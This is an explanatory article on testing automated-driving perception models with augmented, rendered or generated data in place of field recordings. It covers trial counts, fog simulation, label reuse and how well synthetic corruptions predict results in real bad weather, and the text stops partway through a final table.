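# Data augmentation in place of field data for testing perception models

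## Why test a perception model without field data?

A perception model is a learned model that turns the output of cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surrounding objects, including their positions and classes. In an automated car, the software that plans path and speed works from this description, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, the software cannot brake for them. Developers therefore test the perception model separately as well as inside the whole vehicle. They feed it sensor data, compare its output with a reference (usually hand-drawn labels) and count the differences. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) distinguish errors of state (for example, a speed that is too low), errors of existence (for example, an undetected road user) and errors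 of class (for example, a pedestrian classified as a cyclist).

The obvious way to test a perception model is with field data, meaning recordings from real operation or a test track, made with the sensors the system will use and in the conditions it will meet. A test track is a closed road where engineers stage scenes, typically with a dummy in place of a pedestrian. The relevant conditions depend on the operational design domain, which is the developer's statement of the roads, weather, light and speeds in which the system is meant to work. If that domain includes dense fog, the test must include it too. The road-safety institute SWOV reports that the Dutch weather service defines dense fog as visibility below 200 metres.

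Test teams cannot get fog on demand, so developers turn to substitutes for field data. Augmentation alters a real recording by computer, for instance by adding fog to a clear street scene. Rendered data are sensor data that software computes from a 3D scene, which designers have built by hand or reconstructed from recordings. Generated data are images made or edited by a learned generative model, such as a diffusion model. Benchmark datasets are fixed, labelled collections of real recordings that researchers use to compare models, but the recordings come from other teams' sensors and from streets and weather that the developer did not choose.

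### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in dense fog. Treat each encounter with a pedestrian as one trial, assume that the trials are independent, and let p be the probability of a miss. The probability of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that p is below the limit, this probability has to be 5% or less when p equals the limit:

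(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Read the other way round, n independent trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 encounters, every one of them clean, and a single miss pushes the number up to about 47,000. (The 95% is not the probability that the model is good enough. It means that a model at or above the limit would get through the test at most one time in twenty.)

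If dense fog makes up 0.5% of driving, and pedestrians are as common in fog as at other times, a fleet that records at random has to collect about 6 million pedestrian encounters to get 30,000 in fog. The developer can reduce that number by sending cars to foggy valleys in November, but then the result holds only for those valleys in that month.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, made this reasoning well known in automated driving. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial and took the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the limit. The formula above then gives 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The requirement is this low only because the calculation assumes that the fleet never kills anyone. Showing that the cars are 20%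 safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Reported crashes are far more common than deaths, so the test for them requires only 1.6 million miles without a crash, or one month. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence on deaths and injuries, and they named virtual testing among the methods that should supplement it.

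The argument is older than automated cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, trace it to earlier reliability research, which used the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could confirm. They also point out that the arithmetic assumes the probability of failure is the same in every mile and that events in one mile are independent of events in any other.

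A claim about perception is easier to test than a claim about deaths, because perception models miss pedestrians much more often than vehicles kill them. A large fleet could plausibly collect 30,000 encounters in clear daylight. But the claim also has to hold in rare conditions. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to conditions that can trigger hazardous behaviour, and each of those conditions needs its own 30,000 encounters.

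Video provides many pictures quickly but far fewer independent trials. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 30,000 pictures in under 17 minutes. If each pedestrian stays in view for ten seconds, those pictures hold only 100 encounters, and a model that misses a dark coat against a dark hedge in one frame will probably miss it in the next 299. If the model misses none of the 100 pedestrians, the result supports an upper bound of 3% on its miss rate, which is 300 times weaker than the claim. Deciding how far apart two frames must be to count as separate trials is partly guesswork. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume strong correlation while the car has moved less than a metre and little after ten metres, an assumption they call ad hoc.

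Whether a test gives a definite answer can depend on whether it counts frames or whole recordings as independent trials. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained lidar detectors on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They tested whether a rule for rejecting doubtful detections kept the share of wrong ones within a limit after conditions changed, such as from clear weather to rain. When they counted each frame as an independent trial, 168 of their 240 tests gave a definite answer. When they counted each recorded sequence instead, only 5 did, none of them at the limits of 1% or stricter that they had set as real targets. There were too few sequences, as the rain recordings show. The nuScenes validation data contain 968 daylight rain frames, but these come from 24 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and Patel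 and Jung had only 9 to 12 scenes for each test after dividing them up. Even with no errors in 12 independent scenes, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 22%.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that even whole decisions may not be independent, because successive decisions by the same safety monitor may depend on each other. Independence is therefore approximate at best. They also found that if a log records that a failure occurred but not whether it was a missed hazard or a needless intervention, the resulting reliability claim can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the log cautiously.

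Zhao and colleagues show that prior evidence can reduce the number of trials needed, though not enough to reach every target. Such evidence might show, for instance, that a simple, separately verified subsystem will stop the car safely. Redundancy might also reduce the number. If a pedestrian goes undetected only when two perception models both fail, and their failures are independent, each model needs a miss rate of only 1 in 100 to give a joint rate of 1 in 10,000. Fewer than 400 failure-free trials per model would be enough to show this. Gottschalk and colleagues tested the independence assumption on small image-classification tasks and found that errors correlated at close to 0.6, even between networks with different architectures and separate training data. With that correlation, two models that each miss 1 in 100 would miss together about 60 times in 10,000. These results may not carry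 over to road scenes, but a developer who wants to rely on redundancy still needs data to demonstrate independence.

### Danger, labels and new software

Some recordings are scarce because making them is dangerous. The AAA Foundation (2017), an American road-safety organisation, reports that fog or smoke is a factor in nearly one in five fatal pile-ups of ten or more vehicles. Driving an unproven system through dense fog to test whether it detects pedestrians puts real pedestrians at risk. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, makes the same point about on-road testing in general, which exposes road users to the failures it is meant to find. Testing on a track with dummies removes most of this danger, but yields only a small number of similar scenes.

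Then somebody has to label the recordings. Gottschalk and colleagues reckon with 5 to 90 minutes of human work per frame, depending on whether the annotator draws boxes or outlines every region of the image, and with a cost of 0.775 to 22.50 euros. For direct statistical evidence that perception causes fewer deaths than human driving, they arrive at 1.5 trillion labelled frames in the best case and a bill of 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. The fog claim above is far more modest. At the same prices, labelling one frame for each of 30,000 encounters costs between 23,000 and 675,000 euros, which a car maker can afford. Money for labels is thus a smaller obstacle here than finding the fog. (There is also the awkward fact that in dense fog the annotator cannot see the distant pedestrian either. An augmented recording starts from a clear image that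 already has its labels, and this is a large part of its appeal.)

Software changes can also invalidate test evidence. Salako and Muhammad tie every count of correct and failed decisions to fixed operating conditions and a software version, in their example urban roads by day in dry weather at 10 to 15 metres per second with version 5.2. Version 5.3 starts a new count unless the developer can argue that the old evidence carries over. Perception tests are easier to repeat than road mileage because a team can run a new model over old recordings without driving anywhere. But a new camera, or the same camera mounted higher up, needs new recordings. And if engineers use the same 30,000 encounters to find misses, fix them and test again, the final clean run no longer supports the 3/n bound, because the team has fitted the model to those encounters.

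### Training images and test images

Augmentation began mainly as a training method, and a developer will often have a fog generator available because the training team already uses one. The developer could reuse it for testing, but the artificial fog may not be good enough for that, even if training on it made the model better in real fog.

Augmented images that are useful for training a perception model are not necessarily valid for testing it. A training image is useful if it improves the model. For example, a model trained on pictures covered with a crude grey veil may learn to rely more on outlines and less on colour, which may help in real fog even though no real fog looks like the veil. Nobody needs to know how hard the veiled images are compared with real ones, because the model can be checked on real images afterwards. A test on veiled images has no such later check, so the number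 of pedestrians missed is informative only if the veil makes pedestrians about as hard to see as fog does, in the same places. A model trained on the veil will also tend to do well on veiled test images, however it performs in fog.

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, "Useful training data are not necessarily valid test data." They observe that researchers have mostly judged synthetic drone images by whether models trained on them do better on real images, which doesn't show whether the synthetic images are valid test data.

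### What the test is for

A substitute test input should be judged by its validity gap, the difference between the result of a test on substitute inputs and the result the same test would give on field data. This is narrower than the "reality gap" that Lambertenghi and colleagues survey, which covers any difference between a simulated thing and its real counterpart. An artificial street can have many visible flaws that don't affect the test result, and even one that looks perfect can be too easy for the model. A substitute test gives false confidence when the model passes it and then fails in reality. It gives a false alarm when the model fails the test but would succeed in reality, and engineers may then spend weeks repairing a fault that exists only in the test images.

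How much of a gap between augmented and field data a developer can tolerate depends on the use of the test. Developers test to find a model's weaknesses (failure finding), to choose between models (model comparison), or to estimate how often a model fails in operation (rate estimation). An invented example shows how much the tolerable gap can differ between these uses. Two models must stay below a miss rate of 3% in fog, and the developer tests them on field data and on two sets of artificial fog.

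| Test inputs | Model A misses | Model B misses | Verdict at a limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field data | 2% | 4% | A passes, B fails |
| Light artificial fog | 0.5% | 1% | both pass |
| Heavy artificial fog | 10% | 20% | both fail |

Both artificial sets rank the models correctly, so a developer who only has to choose between A and B could use either. But both sets get every rate wrong by a factor of four or five. Light fog produces false confidence in B, and heavy fog produces a false alarm about A. Heavy fog may still be the best of the three sets for finding failures, because it produces the most misses to examine, and an engineer can check afterwards whether a few of them recur in real recordings. However, a search that finds no failures does not show that there are none.

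Synthetic test images sometimes rank models in the same order as real ones. Zhi and colleagues tested four models that detect road debris in drone images, using 76 real images and 200 that an image generator had produced from real drone frames. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections. All four models did worse on the generated images, with the best dropping from 0.742 to 0.667 and the weakest from 0.467 to 0.262, but their order stayed the same. In a second comparison, with traffic detectors and a different set of synthetic images, the detector that came first on real images came last on the synthetic ones. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four detectors scored within about two points out of 100 of each other on the real images and the study gives no confidence intervals for them. It is still a reason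 not to assume that rankings always stay the same. They do when the synthetic images change the difficulty for all models alike, and a developer cannot know whether that is the case without some real images to compare.

Rate estimation has the strictest requirements. The images have to be as hard for the model as real ones, or a field sample has to be used to correct the result, and the mix of conditions has to match real operation. The mix matters because the overall miss rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's share of operation times the miss rate in it. Suppose a model misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air and 1 in 50 in fog, and fog is present in 0.5% of driving. Overall, it misses about 2 in 10,000, and half of those misses happen in fog. A test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy scenes would give a miss rate of about 100 in 10,000, fifty times too high,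 even if every image were perfectly realistic.

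## How are augmented test inputs made, and do they keep their labels?

A test team needs correctly labelled images to count a model's misses. Augmentation changes an image and usually keeps the old label, so nobody has to label the new image by hand. This only helps if the label still fits the altered image, which depends a good deal on how the image was altered.

### Fixed corruptions

The simplest method applies the same operation to every picture, whatever the picture shows. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 synthetic corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects such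 as pixelation. Each has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 altered versions.

Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel value, and a higher severity means larger numbers. To add fog, a program lays a cloud pattern over the image. It generates a new pattern for each image with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid with random values by repeatedly halving the squares and adding smaller random offsets each time.

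Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model on one corruption by adding up its error rates over the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The newer ResNet-50 scores 66% on fog, so it makes about two-thirds as many errors as AlexNet. Its average score over all 15 corruptions is 76.7%. On clean photographs, its error rate is 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so it improves on AlexNet more on clean images than on corrupted ones.

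These scores are made for comparing models. They can't be used to estimate how often a model fails in operation, because they weight every severity equally and nobody has matched "fog, severity 3" to a visibility in metres. The comparison also depends on which corruptions are chosen. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that two corruptions overlap when the models that perform well on one also perform well on the other, and that a benchmark with many overlapping corruptions in effect counts the same ability several times.

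The same work describes common corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that do not affect its semantic content. Reusing the original label relies on this assumption, which can fail at high severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer how models represent images, excludes severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that fog obscures an object's class more often than brightness does, which is one reason they divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. This makes the corruptions easier to compare but does not remove images that no one could classify.

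### Fog computed from distance

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The fog in ImageNet-C can't reproduce this, because the photographs come without distances. Driving recordings often have them, from a lidar or a pair of cameras, and a program can then compute the fog for each pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the pixel's brightness in the clear image, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres and β sets how quickly the fog weakens light. The factor t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The second term is daylight that the fog scatters into the camera from the object's direction. Foggy Cityscapes, for instance, adds computed fog to Cityscapes, a public set of labelled street images.

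Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is −ln 0.05 / β, or about 3/β. If β is 0.06 per metre, visibility is about 50 metres. If this fog has a brightness of 200 and a pedestrian 40 metres away wears a dark coat of brightness 40, then βd is 2.4 and t is 0.091. The coat therefore appears with a brightness of 40 × 0.091 + 200 × 0.909, or about 185.

| Distance | Share of light that arrives | Brightness of the coat | Difference from the fog |
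|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 112 | 88 |
| 20 m | 30% | 152 | 48 |
| 40 m | 9% | 185 | 15 |
| 80 m | 0.8% | 199 | 1 |

In the clear image, the coat would differ from a background of brightness 200 by 160 levels. At 80 metres in fog, the difference is one level, which the camera's own noise would usually hide. The pedestrian label is still correct because the person is still on the road, but no model could find them from this image. A label can therefore be correct for the scene but useless as the expected output of a camera model, and the test team has to decide whether to count an undetected pedestrian like this as a miss.

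Errors in the depth map can make the fog unrealistic. If the map gives the edge of the coat the same distance as the house behind it, the program draws too much fog along that edge. The person then has a pale outline that real fog would not produce, which may make the person easier or harder for the model to detect.

### Fog in lidar data

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back, so the echo has only e^(−2βd) of the strength it would have in clear air. If fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, the echo from the pedestrian at 40 metres keeps 0.8% of its strength, while the camera receives 9% of the light. A program that simulates fog in lidar data multiplies each point's recorded intensity by e^(−2βd) and deletes the points the detector would no longer register.

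The program then has to add scatter from droplets near the sensor, which reflect some of the pulse. Where their echo is stronger than the echo from the object behind them, the program moves the point to a few metres in front of the car. This leaves fewer points on the street and a small cloud of false points near the vehicle. A labelled box that held 60 points on a pedestrian may now hold none, which is the lidar equivalent of the coat at 80 metres.

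### Objects pasted into real scenes

Adding fog or noise doesn't change the contents of a scene, but *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) describes a tool that can change the contents and the label together. (Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs.) The tool uses the Cityscapes images, in which annotators have given every pixel a class, so it can cut out a car or a person along the labelled outline and paste it into another image. It then replaces the old label at those pixels with the new object's class. The tool can also recolour a car, which doesn't change the label.

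A pasted car has to look as if it belongs in the new image. The tool pastes the car at its original pixel coordinates, and only if the vanishing points of the two images, where the parallel lines of the road appear to meet, lie in the same quarter of the frame. The lower left corner of the car's bounding box must fall on road, and the car's median brightness must be within about 2% of the median for the area it covers.

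Woodlief and colleagues generated 150,000 images this way and ran five segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, on each image. In 1,210 of these 750,000 runs, the share of correctly classified pixels was at least one percentage point lower than on the original image. Added cars caused 877 of the drops, added people 280 and new colours 53. In one case, a pasted car hid part of a truck. The model then labelled some of the remaining truck as a building, and its score fell by 23 points.

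Many of the drops came from impossible images. The three researchers checked every image behind a drop of five points or more and a tenth of the rest, and counted a case as false if at least one of them thought the image could not be real. Depending on the model, 11% to 43% of the smaller drops and up to 75% of the larger ones were false. Some cars were too small for their position, and one stood on top of a person walking a dog. The tool also never draws shadows. Although these scenes are unrealistic, their pixel labels all match the pasted objects.

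Sorting out false alarms takes a few seconds per image, which is acceptable when the goal is to find failures. But Woodlief and colleagues inspected only images that had lowered a score, not the pasted pedestrians that the models classified correctly. Some of those may have been easier to classify than real pedestrians because a cut-out edge stands out against the background. Their study therefore estimates how often such tests give false alarms, but not how often they give false confidence.

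Removing an object is harder than adding one. Woodlief and colleagues tried using a learned model to fill the gap left by a car. The image was distorted where the car had been, and nobody could determine the correct label for the generated pixels.

### Learned translation and diffusion editing

A generative model can also learn to turn a clear street image into a foggy or dark one. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) describe such a method from the car supplier Bosch in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*. They record a drive in clear weather in the simulator CARLA, then replay it with the same cars and pedestrians in fog, in rain and at night to get pairs of images that differ only in the conditions. A diffusion model can make the simulated images look more like photographs and add snow, which CARLA lacks. They train a translation network on these pairs and a few real images.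 The trained network converts a real, labelled image from clear to bad weather, and the converted image keeps the original label.

Diffusion models sometimes invent objects or distort existing ones. Shapiro and colleagues deal with this by blending each redrawn image with the simulated original, pixel by pixel, and giving the original more weight where they distrust the diffusion model. For example, they found that the diffusion model draws cyclists badly, so the blended cyclists come mostly from the original.

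They made these images as training data and judged them by whether models trained on them improved. The same flaws would matter more in a test set. If a cyclist is erased but the label remains, a model that correctly reports nothing there is scored as missing a cyclist, and if it detects an invented cyclist that has no label, that counts as a false detection. Blending could also make the test too easy, because the original shows clear weather in some of their examples, and the cyclists would then have less rain or snow over them than the rest of the street. Testing on such images could give false confidence in how well a model detects cyclists, the road users that are hardest to draw.

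### The rule that allows a test to reuse a label

Software engineers call the underlying idea metamorphic testing. A tester who doesn't know the correct output for an input can still check how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Someone testing a sine function may not know the sine of 1.3, but the program must return the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. Such a rule is a metamorphic relation. For a perception model f and a harmless change T, the relation is

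f(T(x)) = f(x)

If the original image x has a label y, the test can require the model f to output the same label for the augmented image T(x), so that f(T(x)) = y. Fog tests reuse labels this way. If the augmentation pastes a car into the image, the label has to change too, and the test requires f(T(x)) = T′(y), where T′ adds the car to the label.

A team can run the version without labels on any recording from its fleet, but a model that misses the pedestrian in both images still satisfies the relation.

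Two tools from 2018 applied the method to driving. DeepTest, by Tian, Pei and colleagues, altered road images and checked whether a neural network still computed nearly the same steering angle. The check allowed small differences because a road rarely has exactly one correct angle. DeepRoad, by Zhang and colleagues, ran the same check on images that a generative network had altered to show rain and snow.

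Some of the transformations in DeepTest may change the correct label. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) lists blur, brightness and contrast among them, along with shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the image. Shifting the whole image to the right makes the car appear further left in its lane, which may change the correct steering angle.

 

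The three researchers found 38 kinds of image perturbation in 20 sources and kept those that still give a valid driving image. They dropped rotation, shearing and reflection, which can turn a road upside down or push it out of the frame, and two learned methods that produced unrealistic pictures. They kept shifting and scaling for a lane-keeping system but not for segmentation, because every pixel label would have had to move with the image.

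Shifting the image did the most damage in one of the two simulators, where the share of roads the lane-keeping system completed fell from 100% to 20%. Some of those failures may be weak evidence about robustness, because a shifted image resembles the view from a camera knocked out of place. Fog reduced the share to 54% in that simulator and to 90% in the other, so even a change that leaves the road in place can give very different results on two sets of rendered roads.

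### How often people disagree with the reused label

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people what altered test images show. They ran five test generators on classifiers for handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each generator starts from an image with a known label, such as "5" or "pizza", and alters it until the classifier predicts a different class. Two change pixels, two steer a generative model, and one redraws the outlines of digits.

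The 220 assessors worked in pairs. Each person chose the class that an image showed or marked it as invalid, meaning that it belonged to no class in the task, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which a pair disagreed about validity. Among the valid images, these shares still showed what the old label claimed:

| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
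| DeepXplore | pixels | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | generative model | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | generative model | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | outlines | 93% | 9% | not tested |

The average for house numbers is 38%. Of the 100 supposed failures Sinvad produced there, the assessors agreed that 67 were house numbers, but only about 6 of those still showed a 5. In most of the other house numbers, the generator had drawn a different digit, so "5" would have been the wrong answer.

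The search encourages these label changes because the generator stops when the classifier's answer changes, whether the image has become a different digit or the classifier has misread the original one. Adding fog of a fixed strength to every image, regardless of the model's output, involves no such search, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to it. A team that keeps thickening the fog until the model fails is running such a search, so the same problem arises.

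Better generative models have reduced label loss only in some tasks. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared two older types of generative model with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, using 364 assessors. The search varies the list of numbers from which a model generates an image and keeps the variants that bring the classifier closest to an error. With the larger of two step sizes, Stable Diffusion produced 73 supposed failures for pizza. Assessors accepted all 73 as valid, and 63 still showed pizza. For teddy bears, 82 of 87 were valid, but only 46 still showed a teddy bear. For house numbers, only 22 of 95 were valid and 4 kept their digit.

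Both studies used images with a single class label, and neither tested street scenes with several road users. They also left out images when assessors disagreed about their validity, and these were probably among the hardest to judge.

### Why automatic checks miss changed labels

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checks. Both use a network, trained on the same images as the classifier, that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar kinds of image better than unfamiliar ones, so a poor reconstruction marks an image as invalid. The checks measure whether an image resembles the training data but don't compare it with its label, so they accept a 5 that has been altered into an ordinary 1.

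The checks matched human judgments of validity in 78% of cases. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including some that both assessors had rejected, because the network had learned to reconstruct almost any texture. On handwritten digits, one check rejected 65 legible images from DeepXplore, largely because their backgrounds were no longer pure black.

An automated check of the labels would have to recognise what each image shows, so it would be another perception model with its own errors. People can check a sample instead. If they inspect 300 randomly chosen pedestrians in altered images and find every label correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of wrong labels. That bound is good enough for finding failures but far too weak to support a claim of 1 miss in 10,000, because if 1% of the labelled pedestrians have vanished from the images, even a perfect model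 will appear to miss 100 in 10,000.

### Should human sight set the limit?

One way to keep labels usable is to alter an image only as far as people can still recognise its contents. For the driver-assistance benchmark, the researchers judged this limit themselves. They strengthened each perturbation until they could not understand the scene, went back one step and divided the range below into five levels. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used an experiment instead, in which about 2,000 participants looked for cars in photographs altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise.

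The same setting, such as "brightness plus 50", may spoil a bright photograph and improve a dark one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visible change, Δv, as 1 minus an established estimate of how much visual information survives. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and close to 1 if almost nothing is left. For frost, the experiment gave a limit of 0.84. Up to that limit, a model must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals. Up to a second limit, 0.91, it must give the same answers as on the originals, right or wrong.

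This justifies the strength of a corruption, which ImageNet-C does not do for its five severity levels. However, the requirement is an average over the whole range, so good results in light frost can hide failures near the limit. The limits also apply only to recognising cars in photographs. Fog was not among the eight changes, and recognising a pedestrian at 40 metres would need a separate experiment.

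Human sight is a reasonable guide to what a camera model can be expected to recognise, but a vehicle may have to work, or stop safely, in conditions where people see nothing. In the earlier example of fog with 50 metres of visibility, a car that takes one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres from 50 kilometres per hour, but needs about 57 metres from 80. At the higher speed, it may be too late to stop by the time the camera can make out a pedestrian. If the operational design domain includes such fog, a test that excludes everything beyond human sight omits the situation in which the car should already have slowed down.

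Such images need a different expected output. For the pedestrian at 80 metres, a test could require the camera model to warn that visibility has dropped to about 50 metres. The model would then fail if it reported a clear, empty road out to 80 metres, even if it had detected every pedestrian that a person could see. A radar might still have to report the pedestrian, because its longer waves pass through fog with little loss.

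## Do results on synthetic corruptions predict results in real bad weather?

Artificial fog may be easier or harder for a model than real fog, even if every label in the test set is correct. To find out, researchers run many models on both altered and real images and compare the two sets of scores, usually with the correlation coefficient r. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship, so a high value means that models that do well on altered images also tend to do well on real ones. Researchers first debated this using photographs of single objects that had not been selected for bad weather.

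### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on difficult ones too, so a good score on corrupted images doesn't prove that it copes especially well with corruption. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates general accuracy from robustness. It gives the example of two models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% on a standard test set to 75% on a harder one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the harder set, but it has lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

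To decide how large a drop is normal, they took 78 ImageNet classifiers without any special training for robustness and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the harder set from accuracy on the standard one. If β(x) is the prediction for a standard accuracy of x, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies on the standard and the harder set. (They fitted the line after converting each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.) Suppose the line predicts 68% for the first model in the example and 80% for the second. Their effective robustness is then +7 and −4 points.

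Taori and colleagues ran 204 classifiers in 213 test conditions. One of their real test sets was ImageNetV2, new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's own test set. For the 78 ordinary classifiers, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost exactly. Most of the others had robustness training or extra training data. Among these others, effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the original test set predicts) to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Several classifiers that withstood corruptions unusually well had little or no advantage on the new photographs.

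This result has limited bearing on weather. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary pictures, so resistance to artificial snow wouldn't obviously help a model there. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many corruptions and pointed out that individual ones might predict better. Brightness and Gaussian blur did predict better, but training on either gave models no substantial effective robustness on the real test sets.

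A developer choosing a model for foggy roads may not care about effective robustness. The better model is the one that misses fewer pedestrians in fog, whether because of robustness or general quality. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on average in a test with neighbouring video frames. Yet the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without that training. Effective robustness does help in judging a substitute test, because a test on artificial fog adds nothing if scores on clear images already predict which model will do best in real fog.

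### Real blur against artificial blur

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found that performance on artificial blur correlated with performance on real blurry photographs, and they disputed the claim that results on synthetic corruptions reveal little about performance on real images. They collected 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". Training with augmented images, which had helped on synthetic corruptions, also helped on these photographs. Because the study compares an artificial effect with the same effect in real images, it is more relevant to testing than a comparison with ImageNetV2. However, it covers only blur, and only pictures that turn up in a search for blurry ones.

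They also collected 30,000 images of drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining two augmentation methods reduced ResNet-50's error rate on these images from 63.9% to 53.2%. Its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed, going from 7.9% to 8.0%, so general accuracy cannot explain the gain. In a later version of their study, Taori and colleagues calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points for this case and agreed that augmentation had helped with a real change in the images.

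Models trained on North American street photographs of shops made roughly twice as many errors on photographs from France, and none of the augmentation methods helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they had tested improved robustness consistently. A model can thus become robust to changes in texture but still perform poorly when the buildings look different.

### The choice of corruptions

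Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, used the overlap between corruptions to look for a better mixture. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs and lighting changes, largely according to whether training on one corruption also helps against another. They drew thousands of random benchmarks from these groups. For 21 models, they correlated the drop in accuracy on each benchmark with the drop on five sets of unaltered images, including ImageNetV2 and a collection of sketches.

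Benchmarks of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 when the corruptions came from only two groups, and 0.716 when they came from all six groups. Benchmarks with three corruptions from every group averaged 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in balanced benchmarks of twelve so that some groups dominated, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to as little as 0.680.

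Laugros and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues had reported for corruptions. The two studies used different models and measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that a model's accuracy on ordinary images would predict. They considered this acceptable because their models had comparable accuracy on those images. A reader who sees only the two coefficients could draw opposite conclusions about the same benchmark.

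The improvement from a better mixture is modest, and none of the five real test sets covers bad weather. A developer can conclude from this work that fifteen corruptions are not necessarily more informative than six, but finding out which six would predict performance in fog requires data from real fog.

### Street scenes in snow, fog and darkness

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared segmentation models' results on synthetic corruptions with their results in real bad weather. They tested 26 combinations of architecture and image-processing network, dating from 2015 to 2023, all trained on Cityscapes street images. They applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the Cityscapes validation images at severity 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. For real weather, they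 used ACDC, a public dataset of about 4,000 labelled street images split equally among fog, rain, snow and night.

Their score was the mean intersection over union, which is an average over classes such as "person". For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

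The table gives the correlations (r) they found. r² is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit to the synthetic scores accounts for. The last column gives the probability that, of two models, the one with the better synthetic score also has the better real score. This probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π if both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. Picking a model at random would give 50%.

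| Synthetic corruption | Real images | r | r² | Chance of picking the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
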